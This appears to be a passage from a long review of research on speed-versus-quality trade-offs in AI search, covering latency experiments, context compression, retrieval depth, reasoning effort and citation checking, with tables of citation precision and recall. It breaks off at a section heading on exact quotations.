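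Microsoft's Bing tested longer delays and reported its results at the same 2009 conference as Google. Slowing the page by two seconds reduced queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to *The Cost of Latency*. Users also took almost two seconds longer to respond when Bing added one second to the loading time, according to DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance*.

Web companies have made results like these part of how they work. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft, Amazon, LinkedIn and Booking.com. It lists "speed matters" as one of its rules, with the caveat that the rules are not provably correct and some have known exceptions.

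In the Harbour Street example, finishing and checking the first sentence took 1.5 seconds. If Bing's losses grew linearly with the delay, that step would reduce queries by about 1.4% and revenue by about 3.2%. An engineer could see those losses on a dashboard within weeks, but would not see the benefit, fewer bad links, unless the company also measured citation support.

But these figures may not apply to AI search. The experiments delayed a page of links that people expected almost at once, whereas an AI answer already takes seconds and saves the user some reading. Brutlag also treats more searches as a sign of greater satisfaction, other things being equal. With a written answer, a second question may equally mean the first answer was poor.

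Even in ordinary search, the effects of other changes can be mistaken for the effect of speed. When Google tried showing 30 results instead of 10, traffic and revenue fell significantly. *Slow Search* (Teevan, Collins-Thompson and colleagues, 2013) gives the extra half-second of loading time as a likely explanation. But those users also had three times as many results to look through, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the wait. Brutlag's experiments are better evidence because they changed only the delay.

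### Questions that merit a wait

In the same paper, Teevan and colleagues from Microsoft and two universities argued that search engines were too fast for some questions. To answer in a fraction of a second, engines ignored word order, reused stored results and searched only part of their index, even though they could miss relevant pages. The researchers proposed "slow search", in which the engine takes extra seconds, minutes or hours when better results are worth the wait.

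They first looked at how people reacted to ordinary variation in Bing's loading times during one week in January 2013. They compared fast and slow instances of the same query, using 4,731 queries that many people had entered. Between the fastest group (500 to 700 ms) and the slowest (1,300 to 1,500 ms), the share of result pages with no clicks rose by 29% for people looking for a particular website and by 16% for people looking for information. Both increases leveled off at the slow end. Because nobody assigned the delays at random, slow pages may also have gone to people with poor connections, who may behave differently in other ways.

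Teevan and colleagues then asked 141 Microsoft employees about their most recent search that had taken more than one query. The median respondent had spent 10 minutes searching, but would have waited only 5 minutes for the best possible response and 1 minute for an acceptable one. People whose search had gone badly would have waited 10 minutes, compared with 2.5 for those who had found the best results. People with very important tasks would have waited 3 minutes, compared with 5 for others. Many respondents didn't trust the engine to do better than they could, and 58 of them commented that they would wait longer if they could be sure of getting what they needed.

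Another survey, of 1,335 people online, found that people were most willing to wait for a perfect answer and least willing to wait for one that was only slightly better. The shortest wait they could choose was one minute, so the results can't show how people feel about another two or three seconds. Both surveys also asked about an imaginary service, and people may be less patient with a real one.

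Deep research now resembles the service that Teevan and colleagues had in mind. Microsoft estimates that it takes several minutes, which is close to the five that the median employee would have accepted. Microsoft also distinguishes between questions in much the same way, advising people to use deep research when completeness matters more than speed.

Teevan and colleagues also describe an early technique similar to query fan-out, in which Crabtree and colleagues sent many related queries to cover different sides of a difficult question. On several small sets of such questions, this raised precision (the share of results that were relevant) by 15–20% over a commercial search engine. It would have needed an average of 56 extra queries per search, though most could have run in parallel. The gain was in finding relevant results, which comes before linking them to claims.

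Teevan and colleagues cite an older study by Barber and Lucas, in which people made more errors when a system responded very quickly because they reacted too quickly. If the same is true of AI answers, readers who wait less might check the links less carefully.

### Faster and more accurate

OpenAI often presents its new fast models as more accurate than the ones they replace. In March 2026 it said GPT-5.3 Instant gave "more accurate answers". In May it described GPT-5.5 Instant, the new default, as more factually reliable and better at deciding when to search the web. It made similar claims for a smaller version in July and for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the May changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more.

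Such claims can be true even if spending less time on an answer makes any one model less accurate. A better model can more than make up the difference, so a quick answer in late 2026 may well be better than a slow one from two years earlier. OpenAI's release notes, however, give no accuracy figures for these models and no measure of citation support. The claims are about whether the answers are true, and a model's answers can become more accurate while its links get worse.

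OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant better balances what it finds online with its own knowledge and reasoning. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant May Show Fewer Links In Web Search Results* (2026) noted that users might therefore see fewer links. Such a change could make answers more accurate while leaving more claims unsupported. Suppose an older model makes ten claims, of which eight are true and seven are fully supported by their links. A newer model that relies more on its training also makes ten claims, of which nine are true but only five are fully supported. Answer accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, while citation recall falls from 70% to 50%. Citation precision could rise or fall, depending on which links the newer model dropped.

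OpenAI also wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer unnecessary caveats. Cutting them makes an answer easier to read, but if the model drops one that matters, the linked page may no longer support the claim, as with the Harbour Street forecast.

In August, OpenAI announced an improvement more closely related to citation support. It said ChatGPT's answers now stay closer to the user's documents, but this applied to attached files, and the company gave no figure.

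## Experiments that shorten what the model reads

Several researchers have changed how much text the model reads while holding the rest of their own systems constant. They gave the model fewer passages, used a faster but less exact search, or applied context compression, which shortens retrieved text by selecting, rewriting or deleting parts of it.

### Six ways of preparing the same text

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. One small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from two collections. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. QASPER contains questions about research papers on language processing, and the model received the whole paper for each question, 4,672 tokens on average. Mody dropped the questions on which the full-text run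 failed, leaving 944 from ASQA and 976 from QASPER.

The model and its instructions stayed the same throughout. Only the preparation of the text changed:

- Full text, with nothing removed.
- Reranking, which here keeps only the top-ranked pieces of text.
- Sentence selection, which copies the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
- Selection with grouping, which also merges near-identical sentences, keeps one of them and cites them all.
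- Rewriting, in which a trained summarizer called RECOMP writes a short summary.
- Word deletion, in which a program called LLMLingua-2 strikes out words it rates as unimportant.

Each shortening method ran with length limits of 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the original text. RECOMP's summaries were 5–8% of the ASQA text and about 1.5% of a QASPER paper, far below most of these limits.

An entailment model then scored every link twice, comparing the claim first with the shortened text that the answering model had read and then with the original sentences behind that text. In both cases, a link counts as precise only if all the text cited for a sentence together supports it, and the linked text either supports the sentence alone or is necessary for the combined support. The table gives citation precision, from 0 to 1, at the 25% budget. The answer score is the share of expected short answers that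 appear word for word in the answering model's response.

| Preparation | ASQA text kept | ASQA precision, text shown | ASQA precision, source | ASQA answer score | QASPER precision, text shown | QASPER precision, source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reranking | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Sentence selection | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
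| Selection with grouping | 26% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting (RECOMP) | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Word deletion (LLMLingua-2) | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

On ASQA, RECOMP's links scored 0.86, the best of the six methods, when the entailment model compared them with RECOMP's summaries, but 0.12, nearly the worst, when it compared them with the sources. When Mody counted claims instead of links, there was a similar gap. The summaries failed to support 17% of the claims, while the original sentences that Mody could find failed to support 88%.

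Mody calls this "attribution laundering", because a claim gets credit for agreeing with text that another program wrote. In one answer, the model wrote that the retrieved documents did not mention a certain killer, and cited a summary containing the same statement. The citation counted as precise under the first score, whether or not the documents mentioned the killer.

The short length of the summaries doesn't explain the gap. Sentence selection still had a source-based precision of 0.42 when it kept only 6% of the ASQA text. But its answer score was 0.15, compared with RECOMP's 0.29, so an engineer who looked only at answer accuracy would have picked the summarizer, whose links were much harder to trace to a source.

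### Keeping a record of each sentence's origin

A program that copies a sentence can store the sentence's number and page with the copy, so a link to the copy leads back to the original. Mody's system kept this record for reranking and both kinds of selection. It had no such record for RECOMP's summaries or LLMLingua-2's shortened text, so it had to look for their sources afterwards. For each piece of compressed text, it ranked the original sentences by shared words, ran the entailment model on the top ten, and kept any single sentence that implied the whole piece. If none did, a link to that piece got no credit.

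This search can miss real sources. Suppose a summarizer read the two invented pages about Harbour Street and wrote, "Weekday cycling rose 18% in the year after the protected lane opened in May." The traffic report gives the 18% and the council announcement gives the month, so no single sentence implies the summary. A link to the summary would score zero even though the two pages together support it. On ASQA, the search found a source for only about 41% of RECOMP's pieces. The score of 0.12 therefore combines claims that the sources don't support with claims whose sources the search missed, and Mody's measurements cannot separate the two.

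LLMLingua-2 scored low partly because Mody's version did not track where each remaining word appeared in the original. Software could do this, since the program only deletes words.

An AI search product that summarizes each page separately can store the page's address with the summary. Its links would then open the right page without a search for sources, so 0.12 is not an estimate of how that design would perform. The summary could still distort a claim from the page.

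### When less text gave better links

Using reranking to cut the ASQA text to a fifth of its length raised citation precision from 0.51 to 0.69 and citation recall from 0.56 to 0.63. A fifth is about the length of one of the five passages, and a model given only one passage has little chance of citing the wrong one. However, the answer score fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The citation gain disappeared with further cutting, as precision fell to 0.38 at 11% of the text and 0.24 at 6%.

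On QASPER, keeping only the top-ranked quarter of each paper lowered precision from 0.48 to 0.39, and precision stayed below the full-text level at every other budget. Evidence in a paper is spread over many pages, so the top-ranked pieces may not include what a claim needs. The comparison also favors the full text, because the model could cite whole paragraphs there but only smaller pieces in the shortened versions, and a paragraph is more likely to contain everything in a claim.

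Sentence selection changed precision much less. On ASQA, precision was 0.43, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.42 as the text kept shrank from half to a twentieth. After Mody corrected for the large number of comparisons, only the first and last scores were clearly below the full-text score of 0.51. On QASPER, precision fell to 0.35 at half the text but rose with each further cut, reaching 0.49 at a twentieth. Grouping similar sentences improved on plain selection in only one of eight comparisons.

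As the budgets shrank, precision fell steadily with word deletion, from 0.16 to 0.03 on ASQA, but not with reranking or sentence selection. This suggests that shortening does not harm links simply by removing words.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Mody used one model with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading AI search products. A stronger model might benefit less from shortening because it can cite better from a full paper, or it might cope better with the gaps that shortening leaves.

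The scoring is a bigger problem. The same entailment model searched for the sources and then scored the links, so an error in the first step could carry over into the second. No people checked its results. Mody rescored 200 questions with another entailment model, TRUE, and RECOMP's two scores were again far apart, at 0.78 and 0.13 on ASQA and 0.44 and 0.01 on QASPER. When TRUE also selected the sources, the source-based scores were 0.14 and 0.03. So the gap doesn't depend on one particular model, though both models used the same kind of search and the same rule that one sentence must support the whole piece.

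Smaller differences are less reliable. While auditing the code, Mody found that it had counted some links as correct even when the cited text as a whole did not support the claim. Fixing this lowered the full-text score on ASQA from 0.56 to 0.51, a larger change than the gap between full text and sentence selection in the table.

Li, Peng and Chen (2026), whose work Mody describes, found a similar main result when they tested Self-RAG, a system that trains a model to decide when to retrieve and to assess its own output. They shortened the ASQA text either with LLMLingua-2 or by keeping only the beginning, and citation grounding deteriorated more sharply than answer quality. Losing later text is a plausible risk in live products too, if DEJAN is right that Google's extracts favor opening paragraphs.

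### Summaries and snippets in 2023

Researchers had seen signs of this problem three years earlier. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores answers and citations automatically. They gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, either five full passages of 100 words or ten shortened ones. ChatGPT had shortened the passages in advance, either by summarizing them or by copying snippets from them. On ASQA, this cut each passage to about a sixth of its original length.

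The table shows citation recall, then citation precision, in percent. QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as the films an actor appeared in, and ELI5 contains "why" and "how" questions from Reddit.

| Questions | Five full passages | Ten summaries | Ten snippets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASQA | 73.6 / 72.5 | 68.9 / 61.8 | 65.3 / 57.4 |
| QAMPARI | 20.5 / 20.9 | 23.6 / 25.7 | 22.9 / 24.9 |
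| ELI5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 51.5 / 48.2 | 50.4 / 45.0 |

The answers became slightly more accurate on all three collections, but citation precision on ASQA fell by 15 points with snippets. Precision did not fall on list questions, probably because their answers are spread across many passages and ten short texts cover more of them than five long ones.

The test changed both the length and the number of passages, so the table alone can't separate their effects. But when Gao and colleagues gave ten full ASQA passages instead of five to a version of ChatGPT that accepts longer inputs, citation precision fell by only 1.5 points. Shortening the passages therefore probably caused most of the loss with snippets.

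Gao and colleagues also let the model open up to three full passages after reading the summaries. On ASQA, this brought citation recall back to 73.4% and precision to 66.5%, but the answers became less accurate. It didn't help with snippets on ELI5. The researchers thought that models of the time were poor at working in such steps, so the experiment is a weak guide to products whose models now open pages routinely.

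Unlike Mody's scores, ALCE's were checked against human judgments. On ASQA and ELI5, the automatic verdict matched the human one 85% of the time on whether a sentence was fully supported, and 78% of the time on individual citations. ALCE used TRUE, the same entailment model that Mody used for the second opinion. But the human judges looked at answers written from full passages, so their agreement with TRUE doesn't establish that it can trace a summary back to its source.

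### How many passages to give the model

Reading fewer pages is a simpler way to save time. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B, another small open model, between one and 100 passages. They tested it on ASQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They also compared two retrieval models, BGE and ColBERT, and found that ColBERT usually led to slightly better answers. The table again gives citation recall and precision in percent.

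| Passages | ASQA, BGE | Natural Questions, BGE | Natural Questions, ColBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.3 / 63.7 | 31.1 / 36.4 | 67.8 / 77.3 |
| 5 | 61.6 / 59.0 | 51.1 / 43.7 | 68.6 / 59.9 |
| 10 | 58.5 / 53.9 | 55.9 / 46.3 | 67.2 / 55.3 |
| 20 | 53.8 / 47.4 | 57.2 / 46.5 | 64.7 / 50.2 |
| 100 | 25.9 / 24.0 | 49.8 / 36.7 | 50.2 / 35.2 |

With BGE on Natural Questions, going from 20 passages to one would lower citation recall by 26 points. With ColBERT, the same change would raise recall slightly and precision by 27 points, because ColBERT's first result was more often useful. A product with good ranking can therefore give its model fewer passages, but if the ranking is poor, the model has to read further down the list to find evidence.

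Giving a model too many passages also made its citations worse. On ASQA, the 100 passages included 69% of those known to contain the answers, compared with 28% for the top five, but citation recall was less than half as high with 100 passages as with five. Djeddal, Erbacher and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation Framework for Attributed Information Retrieval using Large Language Models*, found that most citation scores also declined as they gave more documents to a model with 3 billion parameters. Even with two documents, 79% of the model's sentences were supported by at least one of them, but only 42% were supported by a document it cited. As in the Amazon system that Maheshwari and colleagues studied, the model often had the supporting evidence but cited something else.

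Stronger models may not have this weakness. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's citation recall on ASQA rose from 68.5% to 73.0% when it got 20 passages instead of five, and its precision rose by about one percentage point. Today's products use much more capable models than the GPT-4 of 2023, so extra passages probably distract them less, and cutting passages is less likely to improve their citations.

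### A faster, less exact search

A product can also speed up retrieval without changing the number of passages. An exact search compares the query's embedding with that of every passage in the collection. An approximate search saves time by following a network that links similar passages toward the closest ones, examining only part of the network. Engineers can set how much it examines. The usual measure of its accuracy is search recall, the share of the true closest passages that it finds.

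Leto and colleagues tested search recall of 95%, 90% and 70% with ten passages and reported only a minor effect on performance. That is right for the answers, whose accuracy barely changed. The citations to Natural Questions suffered more:

| Search recall | Natural Questions, citation recall | Natural Questions, citation precision | ASQA, citation recall | ASQA, citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
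| 100% (exact) | 55.9% | 46.3% | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| 95% | 55.3% | 45.9% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| 90% | 52.4% | 43.3% | 55.8% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 41.5% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

Making the search slightly less exact therefore barely affected citation support, but at 70% search recall, about six more claims in every hundred lacked full support on Natural Questions. On ASQA, the decline was smaller and uneven, and the differences between the three approximate settings could be due to chance.

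Answers may hold up better than citations because the model can answer from what it learned in training, which doesn't give it a page to link to. Mistral, for example, got 46.7% of the Natural Questions answers right without any passages.

*Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) found more harm to the answers. Its fastest search settings lowered accuracy, and making up for this required giving the model more documents, which took longer to read. A slower, more exact search could therefore make the whole system faster. The paper did not measure citations.

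### Fewer tokens and shorter waits

Mody counted tokens but did not measure speed. On ASQA, sentence selection at the 25% budget cut the text for answering and checking from an average of 1,169 tokens to 389. That would save reading time, but the compressor also takes time to run, which the token count doesn't include.

This can cancel the gain. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) measured how long several compressors take. LLMLingua-2 needed 393 milliseconds to make a QASPER text four times shorter. For a paper of 4,672 tokens, that removes about 3,500. The user comes out ahead only if the answering model would have needed more than 393 milliseconds to read them:

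break-even reading speed = 3,500 tokens ÷ 0.393 seconds ≈ 8,900 tokens per second

Compression would lengthen the wait with any model that reads faster than this. The exact threshold depends on the hardware and the length of the timed texts. Another compressor in the same comparison took about a minute per QASPER text, while one based on linguistic rules took 9 milliseconds. *Beyond Static RAG* also reports that compressors often take more time than they save on modest graphics chips.

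A product could avoid the delay by compressing stored pages before anyone asks a question. However, it would not know which details the question will need, and the pages might change in the meantime.

### Losing the evidence and losing the distraction

Two further experiments by Leto and colleagues help explain why shortening sometimes damages links and sometimes improves them. In one, they took passages known to contain the answers and replaced some with similar passages that did not. When they replaced half instead of a tenth, citation recall on Natural Questions fell from 72% to 61%. On ASQA it fell less, from 65% to 60%, probably because several passages there often support the same answer. In the other experiment, they kept all the useful ASQA passages and added five similar but unhelpful ones. Citation recall fell from 65% to 59% and precision from 62% to 55%, although the answers remained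 almost as accurate.

Cutting text is riskiest when only one passage supports a claim and the system can't recognize that passage. This is more likely for local facts, recent figures and details deep in a long report than for well-known facts that many pages repeat. Removing distracting passages can help, at least with small models, if the ranking is good enough to keep the evidence.

Cutting text within a passage adds the risk of losing a name, a date or a condition. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation*, found that some compressors dropped such key details. When they controlled how finely one of them compressed the text, it preserved 2.7 times as many entities, such as names and places. For the same reason, *SARA* (Jin, Sharma and colleagues) keeps a few passages as ordinary text and compresses the rest.

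Rewriting is the riskiest method for links, especially if the system doesn't record where each statement came from, and it doesn't always improve answers. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a program that selected original sentences led to more correct answers than a language model's summaries did, while keeping slightly less text (35% of the words versus 38%). Those questions required facts from more than one article, so a summary that drops a needed fact can make a question impossible to answer.

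## Experiments that spend more time on searching, linking and checking

Experiments found that doing more to read pages and check claims improves links, but in the most direct test of longer searching, the extra searching made them worse.

### Working links to pages that lack the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 language models write research reports with the help of web search. The team, from the firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 130 questions from two collections of demanding research tasks. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. Every pair then went through three tests:

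- The link has to open.
- The page has to be on the same topic as the claim. A judge model decides this from the first 5,000 characters of the page.
- The page has to support the specific facts, figures and dates. A judge model fails the link if the page contradicts the claim or lacks it, or if the judge is uncertain.

The table shows eight of the models, including those with the highest and lowest scores for support.

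| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

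For all 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time and led to on-topic pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the cited claims 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The typical bad link in these reports therefore led to a page on the right subject that didn't contain the claim.

Each model may have been tested on fewer than 130 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced a cited report on 83.3% of its questions, which is 25 out of 30 but would be 108.3 out of 130. All 14 shares are consistent with 30 questions per model. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the ranking matters less than the gap between the first two tests and the third.

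### Up to 150 tool calls

The same researchers then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write reports with limits ranging from 2 to 150 tool calls, which are requests to the web search tool. The table shows how often the linked page supported the claim.

| Permitted tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
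| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Claude), which Onweller and colleagues report as about 42%. Relative to their starting scores, the falls were 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

More than half of the fall in GPT-5.4's score came between 2 and 10 calls and a third between 100 and 150, with a loss of only 9 points in between. Claude lost 3 points between 50 and 150 calls, which could easily be chance. The published percentages are consistent with about 40 to 50 judged claims at most call counts for Claude and 100 to 140 at most for GPT-5.4, though multiples of those numbers would also fit. With 47 claims, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5.4's overall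 fall is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact shape of either model's decline is uncertain.

The depth experiment's results are also hard to reconcile with those of the main test. The commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. In the depth experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with a limit of 100 calls and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Something other than the number of calls, perhaps the choice of questions or the instructions, must have greatly affected the scores.

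### What else could explain the fall

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, where a model given more retrieved text mixes up facts and sources. Leto and colleagues did find that small models cite worse when they receive too many passages. But a higher search limit can change the report itself as well as the model's ability to cite sources for it.

One possible cause is the rule for pairing claims with links. If a link comes at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to every preceding sentence that has no link. Suppose a model writes three sentences and puts a link only after the third. If the linked page supports only that sentence, the score is one out of three. Reports that draw on more searching may contain more passages like this, which would lower their scores even if the model placed links as accurately as before.

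Longer reports are a less convincing explanation. If the researchers used the same questions at every depth, the sample sizes above suggest that the number of judged claims hardly grew between 10 and 150 calls. The claims may still have become harder to support. After two searches, a model might write that a city has expanded its bike lanes, which many pages will confirm. After a hundred, it may report how much weekday cycling rose on one street, which only a page with that exact figure can support.

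Deeper searching may also turn up longer documents. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and the paper gives no limit for the support judge. If the same limit applied, a correct figure on page 40 of a report would count as missing. The high relevance scores don't rule this out, because a document's topic is usually clear from its opening.

This method also judges each link on its own, which lowers the score when a claim combines several sources, as in the lawn example. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) attributes most of an apparent difference between two versions of its research agent to judging links separately. Under another setting, the two versions scored 90.5% and 90.4%.

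Evidence is mixed on whether answers with more links have worse links. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 links from ten search models with the pages behind them. A link failed if the page lacked the claim or made it in a different context. As the number of links per answer rose, the failure rate fell from 35% to 28%. This may only reflect which models cite most, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 links per answer with 13% failures, while GPT-5 averaged 5.8 with 42%. Invented web addresses show no simple pattern either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for eight search models, but one of the agents invented only 3.5%.

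The depth experiment is good evidence that more searching doesn't guarantee better links. The researchers would have had to hold the claims and sources constant to show that searching itself makes links worse.

### More reasoning and larger models

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 research papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. They then looked for each reference in public databases. High effort raised the share with a matching record from 78.3% to 84.8%, a gain of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3). The share with correct details, such as the title, authors and year, rose from 61.5% to 71.7%.

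The model had no search tool, and the researchers did not test whether references supported the claims they were cited for. The result therefore applies best to products that answer without searching, where extra thinking may prevent some invented sources. Mobini and colleagues also note that high effort may have shifted the model towards well-known papers, which databases are more likely to list. The model's reasoning summaries mentioned checking more often at high effort, but within each effort setting, papers whose summaries mentioned it more did not consistently have more verifiable references.

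Models that can search usually search more at higher effort. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested this on a fixed collection of documents, so changes to the web could not affect the result. With a small open model, high effort raised answer accuracy from 13% to 35% and the share of needed evidence it found from 17% to 49%. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026), a later test with documents in several languages, recorded a similar gain, with searches rising from about 2 per question to more than 26. In that test, high-effort runs that had to work across languages made over 14 times as many searches as low-effort runs on the original documents, but were only about as accurate. Both experiments measured whether models found the evidence and the answer.

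Seo and colleagues come closer to citation support by comparing models from the same company with and without reasoning.

| Company | Model | Links per answer | Failed links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Sonar | 11.4 | 34.1% |
| Perplexity | Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 8.8 | 40.5% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% |

Reasoning made almost no difference at xAI. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half Sonar's failure rate, but it also gave fewer links. Multiplying the columns gives about 7.5 links per answer without these failures for Sonar and 5.6 for the reasoning model, so citation precision may have risen while some claims lost their links. Only one of the two Perplexity models is a "Pro" model, so they differ in more than reasoning. *Search Arena* (2025) compared more closely matched Perplexity models and also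 found that those with reasoning cited fewer sources. It suggests that reasoning models filter out irrelevant sources before writing.

Larger models, which usually write more slowly, had little advantage. Seo and colleagues compared three pairs of larger and smaller models. Failure rates within each pair differed by no more than 3.1 points, and the smaller model did slightly better in two of the pairs. In Onweller and colleagues' main test, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points.

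### Citing while writing or afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding links while generating an answer with adding them afterwards. It tested both approaches on four collections of questions and claims, using one small open model for nearly all methods. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on correctness, which combines precision and recall against a list of reference sources, and on coverage, the share of those sources that appear in the answer. The fairest comparison is between the basic versions of the two approaches with retrieval.

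| Collection | While writing: correctness / coverage | Time | Afterwards: correctness / coverage | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 0.32 / 0.34 | 6.5 s | 0.34 / 0.62 | 9.1 s |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.17 / 0.58 | 5.5 s | 0.09 / 0.78 | 5.8 s |
| REASONS | 0.28 / 0.80 | 4.1 s | 0.27 / 0.81 | 10.1 s |
| FEVER | 0.77 / 0.70 | 3.0 s | 0.67 / 0.75 | 2.8 s |

Citing after writing covered more of the reference sources on all four collections. It was less correct on three and took longer on three, by 0.3 to 6 seconds. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes citing while writing as the slower approach, largely because of one elaborate method that reasons step by step as it cites and took about 17 seconds on ALCE and LongBench-Cite.

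Adding citations after an answer is written can be fast even when the links are checked. One method retrieves evidence, attaches links and then verifies them. On ALCE, it took 6.1 seconds and scored 0.42 for correctness and 0.75 for coverage, better than the basic version of citing while writing on all three measures. On LongBench-Cite, however, it took 9.7 seconds and was less correct.

Two people experienced in checking citations also reviewed samples of the answers. On average, they found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with links added afterwards and 69% of the others, though these averages mix quite different methods. Oddly, in the automatic scoring, one version that added links afterwards without any retrieval scored 0.88 for correctness on ALCE but 0.04 on LongBench-Cite. Saxena and colleagues prefer adding links afterwards for high-stakes uses, but their tables suggest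 that the better choice depends on the task.

In an earlier experiment by Djeddal and colleagues, citing while writing worked better than adding citations afterwards. When the model received two retrieved documents before it wrote, citation precision was 58% and citation recall was 42%. When it wrote from memory and the system then looked for sources, both were 27%. The researchers attribute the gap to made-up claims, for which a search can't find good support. The order of writing and linking may therefore matter less than whether the model has read any sources before it writes.

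### Adding a check or a repair

The simplest way to use extra computing to improve citations is to write several answers and keep the best one. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) reports tests in which GPT-4o wrote four answers to each ASQA question and an entailment model picked the one with the highest citation recall. Recall rose from 68.5% to 83.4% and precision from 75.6% to 82.3%, while the accuracy of the answers barely changed. If a product writes all four answers at the same time, the complete answer arrives only a little later, but the product can't show the first word until it has chosen an answer. With the invented timings for the lawn question, the first word would appear after at least 7.7 seconds instead of 3.7.

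Li and Ng's method tries several versions of each sentence, scores them and continues from the most promising. It can explore up to 90 candidate sentences for an answer of at most six. Citation recall reached 89.5% and precision 87.1%, but the same entailment model guided the search and graded the result, which probably inflated the scores. Without its guidance on citations, recall was still 81.3%. Letting the language model revise its search queries too many times made the citations worse.

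Checking the finished text can also help when the links are already good. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026) describes a system that judges how original a research paper is. When the system also validated and improved its own report, the share of supported claims rose from 89.9% to 93.7%. OpenAI's deep research, which lacked this check, scored 87.6% despite taking about 1,100 seconds per paper.

*AtomCite* (2026) tested how well three language models correct page references in long documents, and found that they were better at detecting wrong references than at replacing them. The models changed or removed at least 97% of the wrong references and left 88% to 95% of the correct ones alone, but when they proposed a different page, it was the right one only 51% to 59% of the time. At these rates, in an answer with 80 good links and 20 bad ones, a model would change or remove nearly all the bad links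 and also 4 to 10 of the good ones. In another of the paper's tests, the share of repairs that were right fell from 91.8% to 86.9% when the corrector could consider five pages on either side instead of only the neighboring pages.

Repairs can also make an answer less complete. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) tested three repairs on a small model running on a laptop: deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them and giving them new links. Support for claims rose from 44% to 66–69%, while the share of important papers that the reports cited fell from 39% to 27–30%.

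Some improvements to a check add almost no time. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well models check legal citations. The researchers changed the instructions to ask whether the specific cited text supports the claim, and added an example of a page that comes from the right case but doesn't support the claim. The share of hard examples that the models identified then rose by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, depending on the model and collection. The longer instructions give the model slightly more text to process, but require no further search or model call.

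Checking a report against an agent's notes has the same weakness as checking it against snippets. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) shows that unsupported statistics in one agent's notes ended up in the final report, along with their link.

### Requiring exact quotations

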